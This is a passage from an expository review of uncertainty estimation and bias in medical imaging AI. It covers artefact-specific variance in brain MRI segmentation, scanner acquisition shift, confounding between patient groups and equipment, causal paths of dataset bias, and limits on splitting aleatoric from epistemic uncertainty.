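Shaw and colleagues therefore define quality as how well the model can perform its task, not how good the image looks. This affects how researchers should test uncertainty scores. *Uncertainty quantification via localized gradients for deep learning-based medical image assessments* describes a test on CT scans of liver tumours, based on the assumption that a reliable score should rise as image quality falls. This is reasonable for the noise and smoothing in the test, which covered the whole image, but a good score for a liver model should hardly change if an artefact misses the liver.

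### A separate uncertainty for each artefact

Shaw and colleagues built a model that segments grey matter and estimates how much uncertainty each type of artefact adds. This uncertainty is aleatoric and varies with the input. According to *Acquisition-invariant brain MRI segmentation with informative uncertainties*, its sources in brain MRI include blurry boundaries between tissues as well as random noise.

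For each voxel (a pixel in a 3D image), the network produces a segmentation and a variance, σ². Training minimises

L = CE / σ² + ½ log σ²

where CE is the cross-entropy penalty for the segmentation and log is the natural logarithm. A large variance shrinks the cost of an error, but the second term makes it expensive to predict a large variance everywhere. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

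σ² = 2 · CE

The best variance is therefore twice the average penalty on voxels of that kind. For example, if the average penalty is 0.1, the best variance is 0.2. The network learns the uncertainty from its own errors, so nobody has to label it.

To divide the uncertainty by cause, Shaw and colleagues treat the total variance as a sum:

σ² = σ_t² + σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_N²

The task variance, σ_t², is the uncertainty that would be there with a clean scan. Each of the other terms belongs to one type of artefact. The loss becomes

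L = CE / (σ_t² + Σσ_i²) + ½ log(σ_t² + Σσ_i²)

This loss depends only on the total. A task variance of 0.3 and a noise variance of 0.1 give exactly the same loss as 0.1 and 0.3, so training with it alone cannot teach the network which is right. Shaw and colleagues solve this by training several networks in order:

1. A task network trains on clean scans only and learns the segmentation and the task variance.
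2. A teacher network for each artefact trains on scans with that artefact added. An extra penalty keeps its task variance close to the task network's, so any additional variance has to go into the artefact's own output.
3. A student network trains on scans with all the artefacts. Further penalties keep each of its variances close to the one from the matching earlier network.

Shaw and colleagues used 272 ADNI scans without visible faults, 80% of them for training. They added simulated artefacts to about half the images used to train each network, working in k-space to imitate the way real artefacts arise. For a spike, they inserted a value between one and ten times the largest genuine measurement. For blur, they removed fine patterns until the resolution fell by a factor of between 2 and 12. For motion, they moved the image through a random series of positions and combined k-space data from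 each. Simulation avoided the need for labels from human raters, who often disagree about whether a fault is blurring, ringing or ghosting.

They then tested the student network on 140 scans from patients held out of training, with simulated artefacts added. Because they had the clean version of every scan, they could measure how far each artefact lowered the Dice score. They compared this score with the average artefact variance and with two standard measures of image quality, the signal-to-noise ratio (the average brightness of grey matter divided by its variation) and the contrast-to-noise ratio (how clearly grey matter stood out from white matter). They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the scans in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

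| Measure | Correlation with Dice, simulated artefacts | Correlation with rated segmentation quality, real artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact variance | −0.850 | −0.745 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.326 | −0.045 |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio | 0.200 | 0.361 |

The right-hand column comes from 40 real scans that had failed visual inspection because of motion, blur, noise or wrap-around. No clean versions existed, so raters scored each segmentation from 1 to 4 without seeing the scan or the model's uncertainty. The correlation of −0.745 is more persuasive than the simulated result because the simulated test used the same five kinds of artefact as the training data. It also shows that the artefact variance can be used to rank scans even when human inspectors had rejected all of them.

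The artefact variance was less good at telling rejected scans from accepted ones. Rejected scans had higher values on average, but the difference was smaller than Shaw and colleagues expected, partly because many rejected scans had artefacts outside the grey matter. The network also gives every voxel a little variance, even in a clean scan, and this adds up over a whole brain.

#### Limits of the split

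Both correlations use the sum of the artefact variances, so they support the claim that the model can detect harmful artefacts but provide little evidence on whether it can tell which type is present. The evidence for that is mainly example images, and Shaw and colleagues report some leakage, where one artefact raises the variance assigned to another. Blur and motion are especially hard to separate because they can look alike, and adding more types of artefact makes the task harder. Leakage need not affect a decision to rescan, but it could lead an engineer to inspect a working scanner when the problem was patient movement.

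Adding the variances also assumes that the sources of uncertainty are independent. For two sources A and B, the full rule is

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B)

and the model leaves out the last term, the covariance. Suppose mild noise and mild blur each add a variance of 0.2 at the edge of the grey matter. Either alone leaves the edge visible, but together they hide it, so the true increase is well above 0.4. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge such interactions, but modelling them would have made training much more complex.

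The model also assumes that adding noise to a scan leaves the task variance unchanged, because the task variance describes the clean version. Under heavy noise it fell, as Shaw, Sudre and colleagues (2020) had already reported in *A Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Model for Decoupling Sources of MRI Image Quality*, which presented an earlier version of the model that did not include motion artefacts. They attribute this to the network falling back on what is typical in the training data once noise obscures the signal. A low task variance on a very noisy scan therefore does not mean that the anatomy is easy to segment.

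The most important limit for a hospital is that the model does not estimate epistemic uncertainty. It learns variances from errors on its training scans, and nothing in the loss raises the variance when a patient is unlike the people in those scans. Given a clear scan of the 24-year-old, it could report low artefact variance and low task variance, as it would for a clear scan of a typical ADNI participant. The low artefact variance would be correct, since the scan doesn't need repeating, but the low total would not show that the patient differs from the training population. The same problem applies to any artefact that Shaw and colleagues did not simulate. They warn that the model's estimates may not extend to images outside the range of its training data.

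### When uncertainty does not follow image quality

Most models have no separate output for artefacts, so a hospital would have to rely on a general uncertainty score. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues tested one on real movement. The score came from an ensemble of three different programs that outline the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. They used scans of 100 healthy adults, who each lay still for one scan, nodded five times during another and ten times during a third. Differences between people could not explain the results, because the same people appeared in every condition.

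Uncertainty rose as neuroradiologists' ratings of the scans worsened, but the correlation was only 0.30 to 0.36, depending on the uncertainty score. The uncertainty scores were significantly higher for unusable scans than for medium-quality ones, but did not differ significantly between medium-quality and good scans.

Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues suggest that Shaw and colleagues found a stronger relationship because their model was designed to predict uncertainty. The tests also differed in that Shaw and colleagues compared uncertainty with segmentation quality, whereas Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues compared it with scan quality. If a scan looks poor but the hippocampus is still clear, low uncertainty is correct but weakens the correlation with scan quality.

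Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal found that how well uncertainty identifies failed segmentations depends heavily on the type of artefact. They trained a network to segment brain tumours in simulated MRI scans that had none of the artefacts they later tested, and measured its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. A slice counted as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.65. The AUC in the table is the chance that a random failed slice had higher average uncertainty than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

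| Damage, at moderate severity | Mean Dice | AUC for detecting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast shift | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| Noise | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| Occlusion (blank patches) | 0.793 | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.160 |
| Defocus blur | 0.948 | 0.109 |

For occlusion, low resolution and both kinds of blur, failed slices tended to have lower uncertainty than successful ones. A hospital that sent the most uncertain slices to a reader would have caught fewer failures than by picking slices at random. The high Dice scores for blur and low resolution suggest that those figures rest on few failures, and all the scans came from 60 simulated patients. The occlusion result is harder to dismiss because occlusion caused more damage.

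Lost information and unfamiliar appearance may explain this pattern. The contrast shift raised each brightness value to a power, which is reversible in principle, so it destroyed little or no information. But it made the images look very strange, and uncertainty detected the failures almost perfectly. A blank patch destroys information, but if it covers a tumour, the rest of the image may resemble an ordinary slice with no tumour, and the network can be wrong with low uncertainty. Blur could have a similar effect on a small tumour. The score may also miss failures because it averages uncertainty over the whole slice. Uncertainty was highest around the edges of tumours, so a slice with a small tumour would tend to have a low average, even though small tumours are easy to miss.

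*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested a network that outlines blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Severely degrading the images with noise, blur and a fourfold loss of resolution reduced the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.186. The uncertainty scores were affected much less. The probability that a wrong pixel had higher uncertainty than a correct one fell from 0.765 to 0.655, which is still better than guessing.

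The uncertainty scores were much less useful on damaged images. On clean images, passing the most uncertain pixels to a human reduced the error rate among the remaining pixels by 45.6%. The reduction was 25.0% under strong damage and only 7.9% under mild damage. The mild damage consisted of slight noise and a very small blur, yet it lowered the Dice score to 0.517. This suggests that much of the drop occurred because the damaged images were unlike those the network was trained on, but confirming this would require retraining it on damaged images and measuring how much accuracy recovered.

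Maganti's test compares pixels within the damaged images, so it does not show whether the damaged photographs had higher average uncertainty than the clean ones. A clinic would need to know this before deciding to take a new photograph. Maganti recommends flagging whole images when the pixel scores become unreliable. The results for blur and occlusion in simulated brain scans suggest that a clinic should first check that its average uncertainty scores rank whole images correctly.

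Noise can even make a model's answers look more reliable. Diffusion MRI tracks the movement of water to estimate properties of brain tissue, and its measurements are often noisy. *Diffusion MRI with machine learning* (Karimi and Warfield, 2024) reports that older estimation methods give more variable results as noise increases, so users can tell that the estimates are unreliable. Machine learning methods can instead give deceptively consistent results on noisy data.

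A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a tissue property has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, and each measurement x adds noise with standard deviation s. If the property and the noise are both normally distributed, a network that minimises squared error learns to estimate the property as x / (1 + s²). As the noise increases, this estimate moves closer to the average.

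| Noise (s) | Spread of repeated measurements | Spread of the network's estimates | Network's average estimate when the true value is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

When the noise triples, the network's estimates become more consistent but less accurate. *Spherical convolutional neural networks can improve brain microstructure estimation* notes that this kind of bias makes real brain maps look too smooth, which a clinician could easily mistake for good image quality.

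An uncertainty score differs from consistency across repeated measurements, and a suitable score can still reveal the noise. Karimi and Warfield cite a diffusion MRI study in which uncertainty estimates reflected the noise level. The study combined Monte Carlo dropout with a learned variance, as Shaw and colleagues also did.

The bias harms patients with unusual tissue most. *Training data distribution significantly impacts the estimation of tissue microstructure* (Gyori, Palombo and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks trained on simulated signals for tissue values typical of healthy brains gave consistent but inaccurate estimates for atypical tissue. When the training values instead covered the whole plausible range evenly, estimates for atypical tissue tended to be more accurate, though estimates for typical tissue could become less consistent. A noisy scan of an unusual patient can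 therefore produce a steady, normal-looking result, because noise pulls the estimate towards the average set by the training data.

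## When patient group, scanner and image quality go together

Suppose a third patient comes to the hospital with a suspected stroke. She is 60, an age well represented in the training data, and she lies still during the scan. But the hospital has just bought a scanner from a manufacturer whose machines produced almost none of the training images. Its images are as sharp as the old scanner's but have slightly different contrast. A radiologist can read them without difficulty, but the model may still be unsure or wrong.

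The new scanner has caused an acquisition shift, a difference between the training images and new images that comes from the scanner, its settings or its software. An acquisition shift may leave image quality unchanged. For example, two makes of mammography scanner can produce equally clear images that look different because their software processes the raw data differently.

Although the cause is technical, the 60-year-old's scan, like the 24-year-old's, calls for a radiologist's review and more training data rather than a repeat scan. The 60-year-old's case requires training images from the new scanner, which could show patients of many ages, while the 24-year-old's requires images of more young patients.

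### Clear images from an unfamiliar scanner

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, trained a foundation model (a general-purpose network that developers later adapt to particular tasks) on 1.55 million brain MRI scans from one New York health system. They compared its AUC for four conditions, including dementia and brain cancer, across age, sex, race and scanner manufacturer. Performance was broadly similar across patient groups. The main gaps were between scanner manufacturers, on two of the three types of MRI sequence. Siemens scanners were the most common in the training data.

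Huang and colleagues attribute the gaps to this imbalance rather than to a systematic failure of the model. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the mix of scanners. The other makes might also have produced noisier images or been used on different patients. They measured the gap as the highest AUC minus the lowest, which tends to be larger when there are several small groups, even if the groups differ only by chance.

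Dsouza, Yang and colleagues (2026), most of them from the scanner manufacturer GE HealthCare, examined the effect of scanner make in *A4-MR*. They used 718 prostate MRI studies for which biopsy or surgery had settled the diagnosis. They kept each of five foundation models fixed and trained a small classifier on its output to detect clinically significant cancer. With AUC scored out of 100, every model scored 9 to 10 points lower on GE scans than on Siemens scans. Classifiers trained only on GE scans lost 10 to 18 points on Siemens scans.

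The amount of training data did not explain the loss, because a classifier trained on both makes did as well as one trained on the same number of Siemens scans. When Dsouza and colleagues cropped each scan to the prostate and reran their model, the gap between the makes fell to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. Cropping can't add information to an image, so if it narrowed the gap by improving the GE results, the GE scans must already have contained what the model needed, and there would have been no reason to rescan the patients.

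Kidney ultrasound shows a similar pattern. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) tested SonoBase, a model that outlines an organ after a user marks it with a single point or a box. The scores are the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, as a percentage of the total area the two cover.

| Scanner maker | Sample size | Score with a point | Score with a box |
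|---|---|---|---|
| Acuson | 17 | 78.3 | 87.8 |
| GE | 51 | 68.6 | 88.5 |
| Philips | 260 | 58.7 | 88.8 |
| Siemens | 47 | 52.7 | 87.9 |
| Toshiba | 47 | 35.6 | 89.2 |

A box reveals much of the answer, so all the scores should rise. But the Toshiba images went from the lowest score to the highest, which would be surprising if they were too poor to show the kidney's edge. Image quality made much less difference in a separate set of heart ultrasounds, where the score with a point was 85.2 on good images and 82.7 on poor ones. The comparison is rough because the organs and patients differ.

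A model can perform worse on images from one make of scanner even when that make was common in training. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), performance was 6% lower on images from Fujifilm, the most common make with 38% of the data, than on images from Carestream, which had 24%. This was probably because some original Fujifilm images were wrongly tagged as derived from other images. Adding more Fujifilm images with the same error would not close the gap.

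### How patient group and acquisition become confounded

In the 60-year-old's case, only the scanner was new, but unfamiliar scanners often come with unfamiliar patients. Two possible causes are confounded when they vary together, so either could explain a difference in results.

Hospitals differ in both their patients and their equipment. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of articles from 2015 to 2019, which found that the data for imaging AI came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, with none from 34 US states. A hospital in one of those 34 states may differ from the training hospitals in its scanners as well as in its patients' ages and ethnicities.

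The differences can be larger between countries. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) used scans of 88 people from three diagnostic centres in Nigeria, whose scanners had magnetic field strengths of 0.3 to 1.5 tesla. The ADNI scans that Dsouza and colleagues used came from 1.5 and 3 tesla scanners, and a stronger field generally gives a less noisy image. If a model trained on ADNI did badly on the Nigerian scans, one could not tell from the results alone whether the patients or the scanners were responsible. The healthy Nigerian participants were also much younger than those with dementia, with average ages of 34 and 65, so a model could seem to detect dementia when it was only recognising older brains.

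Confounding also occurs within a single dataset. ADNI moved from 1.5 to 3 tesla scanners between phases and also changed its image processing. With one decision threshold for everyone, Dsouza and colleagues' model had a detection rate for Alzheimer's that was 14.9 percentage points lower on the 3 tesla scans, and a false alarm rate among healthy people that was 10.5 points lower. The scanners, the processing and differences between the participants could all have contributed.

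Illness affects how hospitals take images. Patients who can stand usually have a chest X-ray taken from back to front, while immobile or critically ill patients more often have one from front to back. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* describes front-to-back images as often having lower resolution and making the heart look larger. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that 60.5% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital with many intensive-care and emergency patients, were portable front-to-back X-rays. A patient group that tends to be sicker on reaching hospital will have more front-to-back images.

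A patient's body can also affect image quality. In a larger patient, more tissue absorbs the X-rays before they reach the detector, so the image is grainier. Small children and people with tremor or confusion may struggle to keep still during an MRI scan.

Poor image quality can even create under-representation. Huang and colleagues discarded about 5% of their scans before training for faults such as severe noise or missing brain tissue, which they attribute mainly to patient factors such as motion. Any group that moves more would lose more of its scans. The filter measured how closely each scan matched a standard brain template, so it might also have removed some clear scans of unusual brains. They had good reason to filter, since performance fell when they added 25,000 rejected scans to a reduced training set.

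A simple model shows why confounding is hard to undo. Suppose a patient's expected error is

error = a + b·G + c·S

where G is 1 for members of the patient group and 0 for everyone else, and S is 1 for scans from the new scanner and 0 for the rest. If every member of the group uses the new scanner and nobody else does, then G always equals S, and the data reveal only the sum b + c. A gap of 10 percentage points could come entirely from the group, entirely from the scanner, or from both.

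A few exceptions allow b and c to be estimated separately, but not precisely. If r is the correlation between G and S, the variance of the estimate of b is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if G and S were uncorrelated. When r is 0.9, this factor is 5.3, so a study would need about five times as many patients for the same precision.

### Causal paths and their remedies

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, argue that developers need to know how a bias arose before they can choose a remedy. They divide the contents of an image into features that the disease causes, X_Z, and features that reveal the patient's group, X_A. A dataset is unbiased in their sense if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label Y once the disease features are known:

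P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

This fails if the disease is more common in one group, if it looks different in one group, or if experts label the groups by different standards. Jones and colleagues call these prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities. The features that distinguish groups can also come from the scanner. If patients in different places use different machines, traces of the machine settings can reveal where a patient lives.

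The same performance gap can arise along several causal paths:

| Causal path | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Group → anatomy → image | Breast density differs between men and women | More examples from the group, or another type of scan if the anatomy hides the disease |
| Group → hospital → scanner → image | One district's hospital has a different scanner | Training images from that scanner if its images are clear, or better equipment if they are poor |
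| Group → disease stage → image | One district refers patients for ultrasound later | Earlier referral, and training images from the same stages of disease in every district |
| Group → hospital → label | Labelling software handles reports in one language badly | Consistent new labels |

The breast, referral and language examples come from Jones and colleagues. In the referral example, one district refers patients at a later stage than another, so the disease looks more advanced there. A network can learn to recognise each district from traces of its scanner and apply a different rule to each, but those rules may fail once the districts refer patients at the same stage. Jones and colleagues think it is unclear whether any general method other than collecting better data can correct this.

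They also distinguish fair paths, which a model should use, from unfair ones, which it should not. A rough test is whether the path would still exist in an unbiased health system. Differences in breast density would remain, so a model should take them into account, but late referral in one district would disappear, so a model should not rely on it.

The distinction matters because some methods train a network to ignore anything that reveals a patient's group. Jones and Glocker (2025) prove in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that if new patients are distributed exactly like the training patients, removing group information that an ordinary network would use also removes information about the disease. These methods can help only if the training data contain a bias that will be absent when the network is used.

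How far a bias affects one group depends partly on how easily a network can recognise the group. Jones and Glocker write the prediction for an image x as

p(y | x) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

where a is the patient's group. If the image reveals the group, p(a | x) is close to 1 for that group, and the network can apply a separate rule to it. Classifiers could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.99 on MIMIC-CXR X-rays but only 0.64 on one set of retinal photographs.

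Jones and Glocker then labelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy and trained disease classifiers on the altered data. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any dataset where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, probably because the network learned one rule for everyone and the correct labels outweighed the wrong ones. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, accuracy for the mislabelled group tended to fall more. The same reasoning suggests that if a network can recognise a hospital's scanner, that hospital's labelling mistakes will mostly harm its own patients.

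Developers often can't tell from the data alone which path applies. Jones and colleagues give pairs of medical examples, one fair and one unfair, that would produce the same pattern in a dataset. To tell them apart, developers need to know how the hospitals referred, scanned and diagnosed their patients.

### Acquisition settings and race in chest X-rays

A dispute about chest X-rays shows why the cause of a gap between patient groups matters. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained on three large datasets wrongly reported patients as healthy more often in historically underserved groups.

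Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not show why error rates differed between groups. In CheXpert, for example, X-rays showed no finding in 7% of White women and 9% of Black women over 40, compared with 15% and 21% of those under 40. When these rates differ so much, a single decision threshold can produce different error rates even if the model reads everyone's images equally well, and adjusting the threshold may be enough to correct this.

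If doctors had underdiagnosed one group in the original reports, the test labels would contain the same mistakes as the training labels. A model that had copied the doctors' bias could then look fairer than one that made correct diagnoses. The only reliable remedy might be to label the images again.

Image acquisition is another possible cause. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. Body size didn't explain this, because body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and networks still reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, showed that acquisition settings affect how AI recognises race, and that mitigating their effects reduces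 underdiagnosis bias.

An invented example shows how settings could have both effects. Suppose that 60% of group A's X-rays are portable, compared with 40% of group B's, and that the groups are the same size. A portable image then has a 60% chance of coming from group A, so the type of image gives a clue to the patient's group. Suppose also that the model misses disease in 30% of diseased patients with portable images and 10% of those with standard images, whatever their group. Its overall miss rates are

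Group A: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%

Group B: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%

If the developers set a separate threshold for each type of image so that the model misses 20% of disease on both types, the two groups will have the same miss rate. The developers don't need to know anyone's race to do this. Collecting more images from group A might do little, because the model already reads both groups' images equally well.

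Lotter's result shows that part of a gap between racial groups can have a technical cause, though acquisition settings may not explain all underdiagnosis or all of a network's ability to recognise race.

### ECG cables

Equipment visible in an image can also link a patient's group to the model's errors. Olesen and colleagues, who traced much of the gap in pneumothorax detection between men and women to chest drains, also studied atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. They grouped X-rays that the network represented in similar ways, separately for patients with and without atelectasis. They then identified the clusters where the network's probabilities were closest to the correct answers and those where they were furthest away.

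When they looked at the images, these clusters seemed to differ in how many showed ECG cables, the wires that connect a patient to a heart monitor. Olesen and colleagues checked 100 images from each cluster:

| Patients | Images with cables, worst cluster | Images with cables, best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The network did badly on patients who had heart-monitor cables but no atelectasis, and did better on patients with atelectasis when cables were visible, as expected if it treated cables as a sign of the disease. Patients on a heart monitor are often sicker, so the cables may indicate more severe illness.

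Olesen and colleagues suggest that cables could explain why networks detect atelectasis better in one sex than the other. They balanced the test set for chest drains but not for cables, so the link to the gap between the sexes remains a hypothesis. The people who checked the images were not radiologists, and they looked only at the extreme clusters. If the hypothesis is right, adding images of the disadvantaged sex would help less than adding images of healthy lungs with cables and collapsed lungs without them.

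### AI reconstruction

Hospitals increasingly use AI to produce clean images from low-dose X-rays or shortened MRI scans. The reconstruction network uses patterns from its training images to fill in what the measurements lack, so it could affect patient groups differently even if they were all scanned on the same machine. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) tested this on CheXpert X-rays and 501 MRI exams of brain tumours. They simulated a lower dose or a faster scan, reconstructed the images with three types of network, and gave the results to diagnostic models trained on the original images.

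For classification, they measured bias by the equalised odds difference. This is the largest difference between groups in how often the model reports a disease, either among patients who have it or among patients who don't:

EODD = max |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a_i) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a_j)|

Here Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct one and A the patient's group. For example, if a model detects 80% of cases in men and 76% in women, with false alarm rates of 10% and 13%, the EODD is 0.04.

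Overall accuracy hardly changed. The average AUC on X-rays varied by only about 1% across noise levels, while a standard measure of image quality fell by about 9%. For each patient attribute, Wohlrapp and colleagues made 36 comparisons on the X-rays, one for each combination of 12 findings and three reconstruction networks:

| Attribute | Average EODD on original images | Significant increases in bias | Significant decreases in bias |
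|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.05 | 8 | 0 |
| Age | 0.17 | 4 | 8 |
| Race | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

At the significance level used, chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 tests. Across all tasks, including MRI, the median increase in bias for sex was 24%, which, for a bias of 0.05, is only about one percentage point. Some individual changes were around five percentage points, which could affect many patients in a large screening programme. No changes on MRI were significant, and the estimates for race were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

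Wohlrapp and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by giving every patient group equal weight when they fine-tuned the reconstruction networks, but this had limited success. Unequal group sizes in the reconstruction training data therefore probably don't fully explain the bias. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would miss these changes, and a radiologist might see nothing wrong with the images.

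### Whether to adjust for image quality

When one group has more poor images, comparing the groups only on images of similar quality can hide injustice. Suppose a model is right on 90% of clear images and 70% of poor ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. In group A, 10% of images are poor. In group B, 40% are poor because the local hospital has an old scanner. The model is right for 88% of group A and 82% of group B, a gap of 6 percentage points that disappears after adjustment for image quality.

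A developer could report zero difference between groups after adjusting for image quality and call the model fair, although patients in group B would still get more wrong answers. Image quality lies on the causal path from a patient's group to the model's errors, so the adjusted result leaves out the harm caused by worse images. Under Jones and colleagues' test, this path is unfair because an unbiased health system would not give one group worse scanners.

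The raw gap can also mislead on its own. The developers might respond to the 6-point gap by collecting more clear images from group B, although the model already reads those as accurately as clear images from group A. It is better to report both figures. The raw gap describes the service patients now receive, and the adjusted gap estimates how much of the difference would remain if both groups had equally good images. In this example, the two figures suggest examining the hospital's scanner. Training on more poor images might also help if the blur or noise has not destroyed the information. An adjusted gap of 5 points would instead suggest examining the training data, the labels or the patients' anatomy.

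If a quality score measures similarity to a standard brain, as Huang and colleagues' filter did, it may rate an unusual but clear scan as poor, and adjusting for quality could then hide under-representation too. Neither gap includes patients whose scans the hospital discarded for poor quality, so an audit should also report how many scans each group lost this way.

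## Whether a model can split its own uncertainty by cause

Hospitals often can't tell which scans come from patients the model has rarely seen, or which artefacts matter for its task. It would help if the model's own aleatoric and epistemic estimates could reveal this. The argument for relying on them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Artefacts raise only aleatoric uncertainty.
2. Scarce training data raise only epistemic uncertainty.
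3. A change in one type of uncertainty does not affect the estimate of the other.
4. Therefore, a high aleatoric estimate points to an artefact and a new scan, while a high epistemic estimate points to under-representation and a human reader.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) give almost the same example with photographs in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. If an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar, only the epistemic estimate should rise, and the system should ask a human. If something hides the object, only the aleatoric estimate should rise, and someone should take a new picture. They report that in practice, the unfamiliar object also lowers the aleatoric estimate, and the hidden object also raises the epistemic estimate.

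The conclusion would be too strong even if all three premises were true. Aleatoric uncertainty has other sources besides artefacts. A clear scan of very early disease may leave the diagnosis open, and a repeat scan would be just as inconclusive. Epistemic uncertainty also has several sources. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) lists variation between training runs, variation between possible training sets, and domain shift, where the new data come from a different process than the training data. An unfamiliar age group, a new scanner and an unfamiliar artefact could all count as domain shift, so a high epistemic estimate would not show which was responsible.

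### Artefacts also raise epistemic estimates

Most artefacts raise both types of uncertainty, so they could plausibly raise both of a model's estimates. Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) tested this in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* by training networks on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, which has small pictures of ten kinds of object, and SVHN, which has house numbers. They divided the images among ten simulated sites, which trained a shared model without pooling their data.

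Some runs added random noise to a share of the images at some sites. Others left the images unchanged but gave a share of them wrong labels. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that an altered example scored higher than an unaltered one from the same site.

| Score | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Noise, SVHN | Wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | Wrong labels, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric (mean entropy) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
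| Epistemic (mutual information) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Learned aleatoric variance | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Penalty on the supplied label | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Noise raised both entropy-based estimates. It raised the aleatoric one slightly more reliably, but the difference is too small to identify the cause of uncertainty in a single image. The epistemic estimate rose even though the training data also contained noisy images. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.65 when two sites had noise in 20% of their images, and 0.55 when eight sites had noise in 60%. This drop as noise became more common fits the idea that noise raises epistemic uncertainty partly because it is unfamiliar. It doesn't prove it, since the aleatoric estimate's AUC also fell, from 0.68 to 0.60.

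The learned variance came from a separate output of the network, trained to predict uncertainty directly. On SVHN it tended to be lower for noisy images than for clean ones, and Scott and colleagues could not explain why. Shaw and colleagues' artefact-specific network also used learned variances, but they trained it on examples of each artefact and checked the result against segmentation errors. Without such a check, a hospital should not assume that a learned variance will rise when an image has artefacts.

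None of the uncertainty scores detected wrong labels, which makes sense because they depend only on the image, and a wrong label doesn't change it. The penalty on the supplied label worked much better because it compares the label with the model's prediction. An audit that looked for mislabelled scans among the most uncertain ones could therefore miss most of the mistakes. But the test used random errors. If radiologists consistently labelled one kind of bleed as healthy, the model might learn the mistake, and the penalty could miss it too.

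### Scarcity also affects aleatoric estimates

Epistemic estimates can respond to missing patient groups. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, trained networks on intensive-care records to predict patient deaths, then applied them to newborns. Mutual information, the epistemic estimate, was higher for a newborn than for a patient like those in the training data about 80% of the time. The records were tables of measurements, not images, and the test did not show whether the aleatoric estimate rose too.

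De Jong and colleagues removed one category from the training images and tested whether the model's epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty estimates were later higher for that category. In theory, only the epistemic estimate should be. For deep ensembles with the standard entropy formulas, the aleatoric estimate detected the missing category almost as well, with an AUC of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, compared with 0.70 and 0.79 for the epistemic estimate. A missing patient group differs from a missing category in that its images may closely resemble everyone else's, but in this test even a total lack of examples affected both estimates.

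The formulas partly explain this. Suppose an ensemble was trained on no patients like the one being scanned, and its members' haemorrhage probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their mean is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The average entropy of the members is 0.72 bits, which the formulas count as aleatoric, leaving only 0.28 bits as epistemic. Most of the uncertainty therefore appears to come from the image, even though the ensemble had no training on such images. The epistemic part would reach 1 bit only if half the members output 0 and the other half output 1.

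Wimmer and colleagues point out that the aleatoric estimate is an average over possible outcome probabilities, weighted by how plausible each is under the current model. If those weights are wrong, the estimate can be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which without knowing the true probabilities.

A model can split its uncertainty incorrectly on inputs outside its training data. In an early experiment, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*) trained networks to predict a curve from noisy points, with noise that grew from left to right. Beyond the last training point, the true noise kept growing, but the ensemble's estimate of it (the aleatoric uncertainty) stayed constant. In the same way, a medical model could underestimate the effect of noise on a scan from a patient unlike those it was trained on.

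### The one-bit limit

The entropy formulas also make the two estimates compete for a fixed total. For a yes-or-no question the total cannot exceed 1 bit, so

epistemic ≤ 1 − aleatoric

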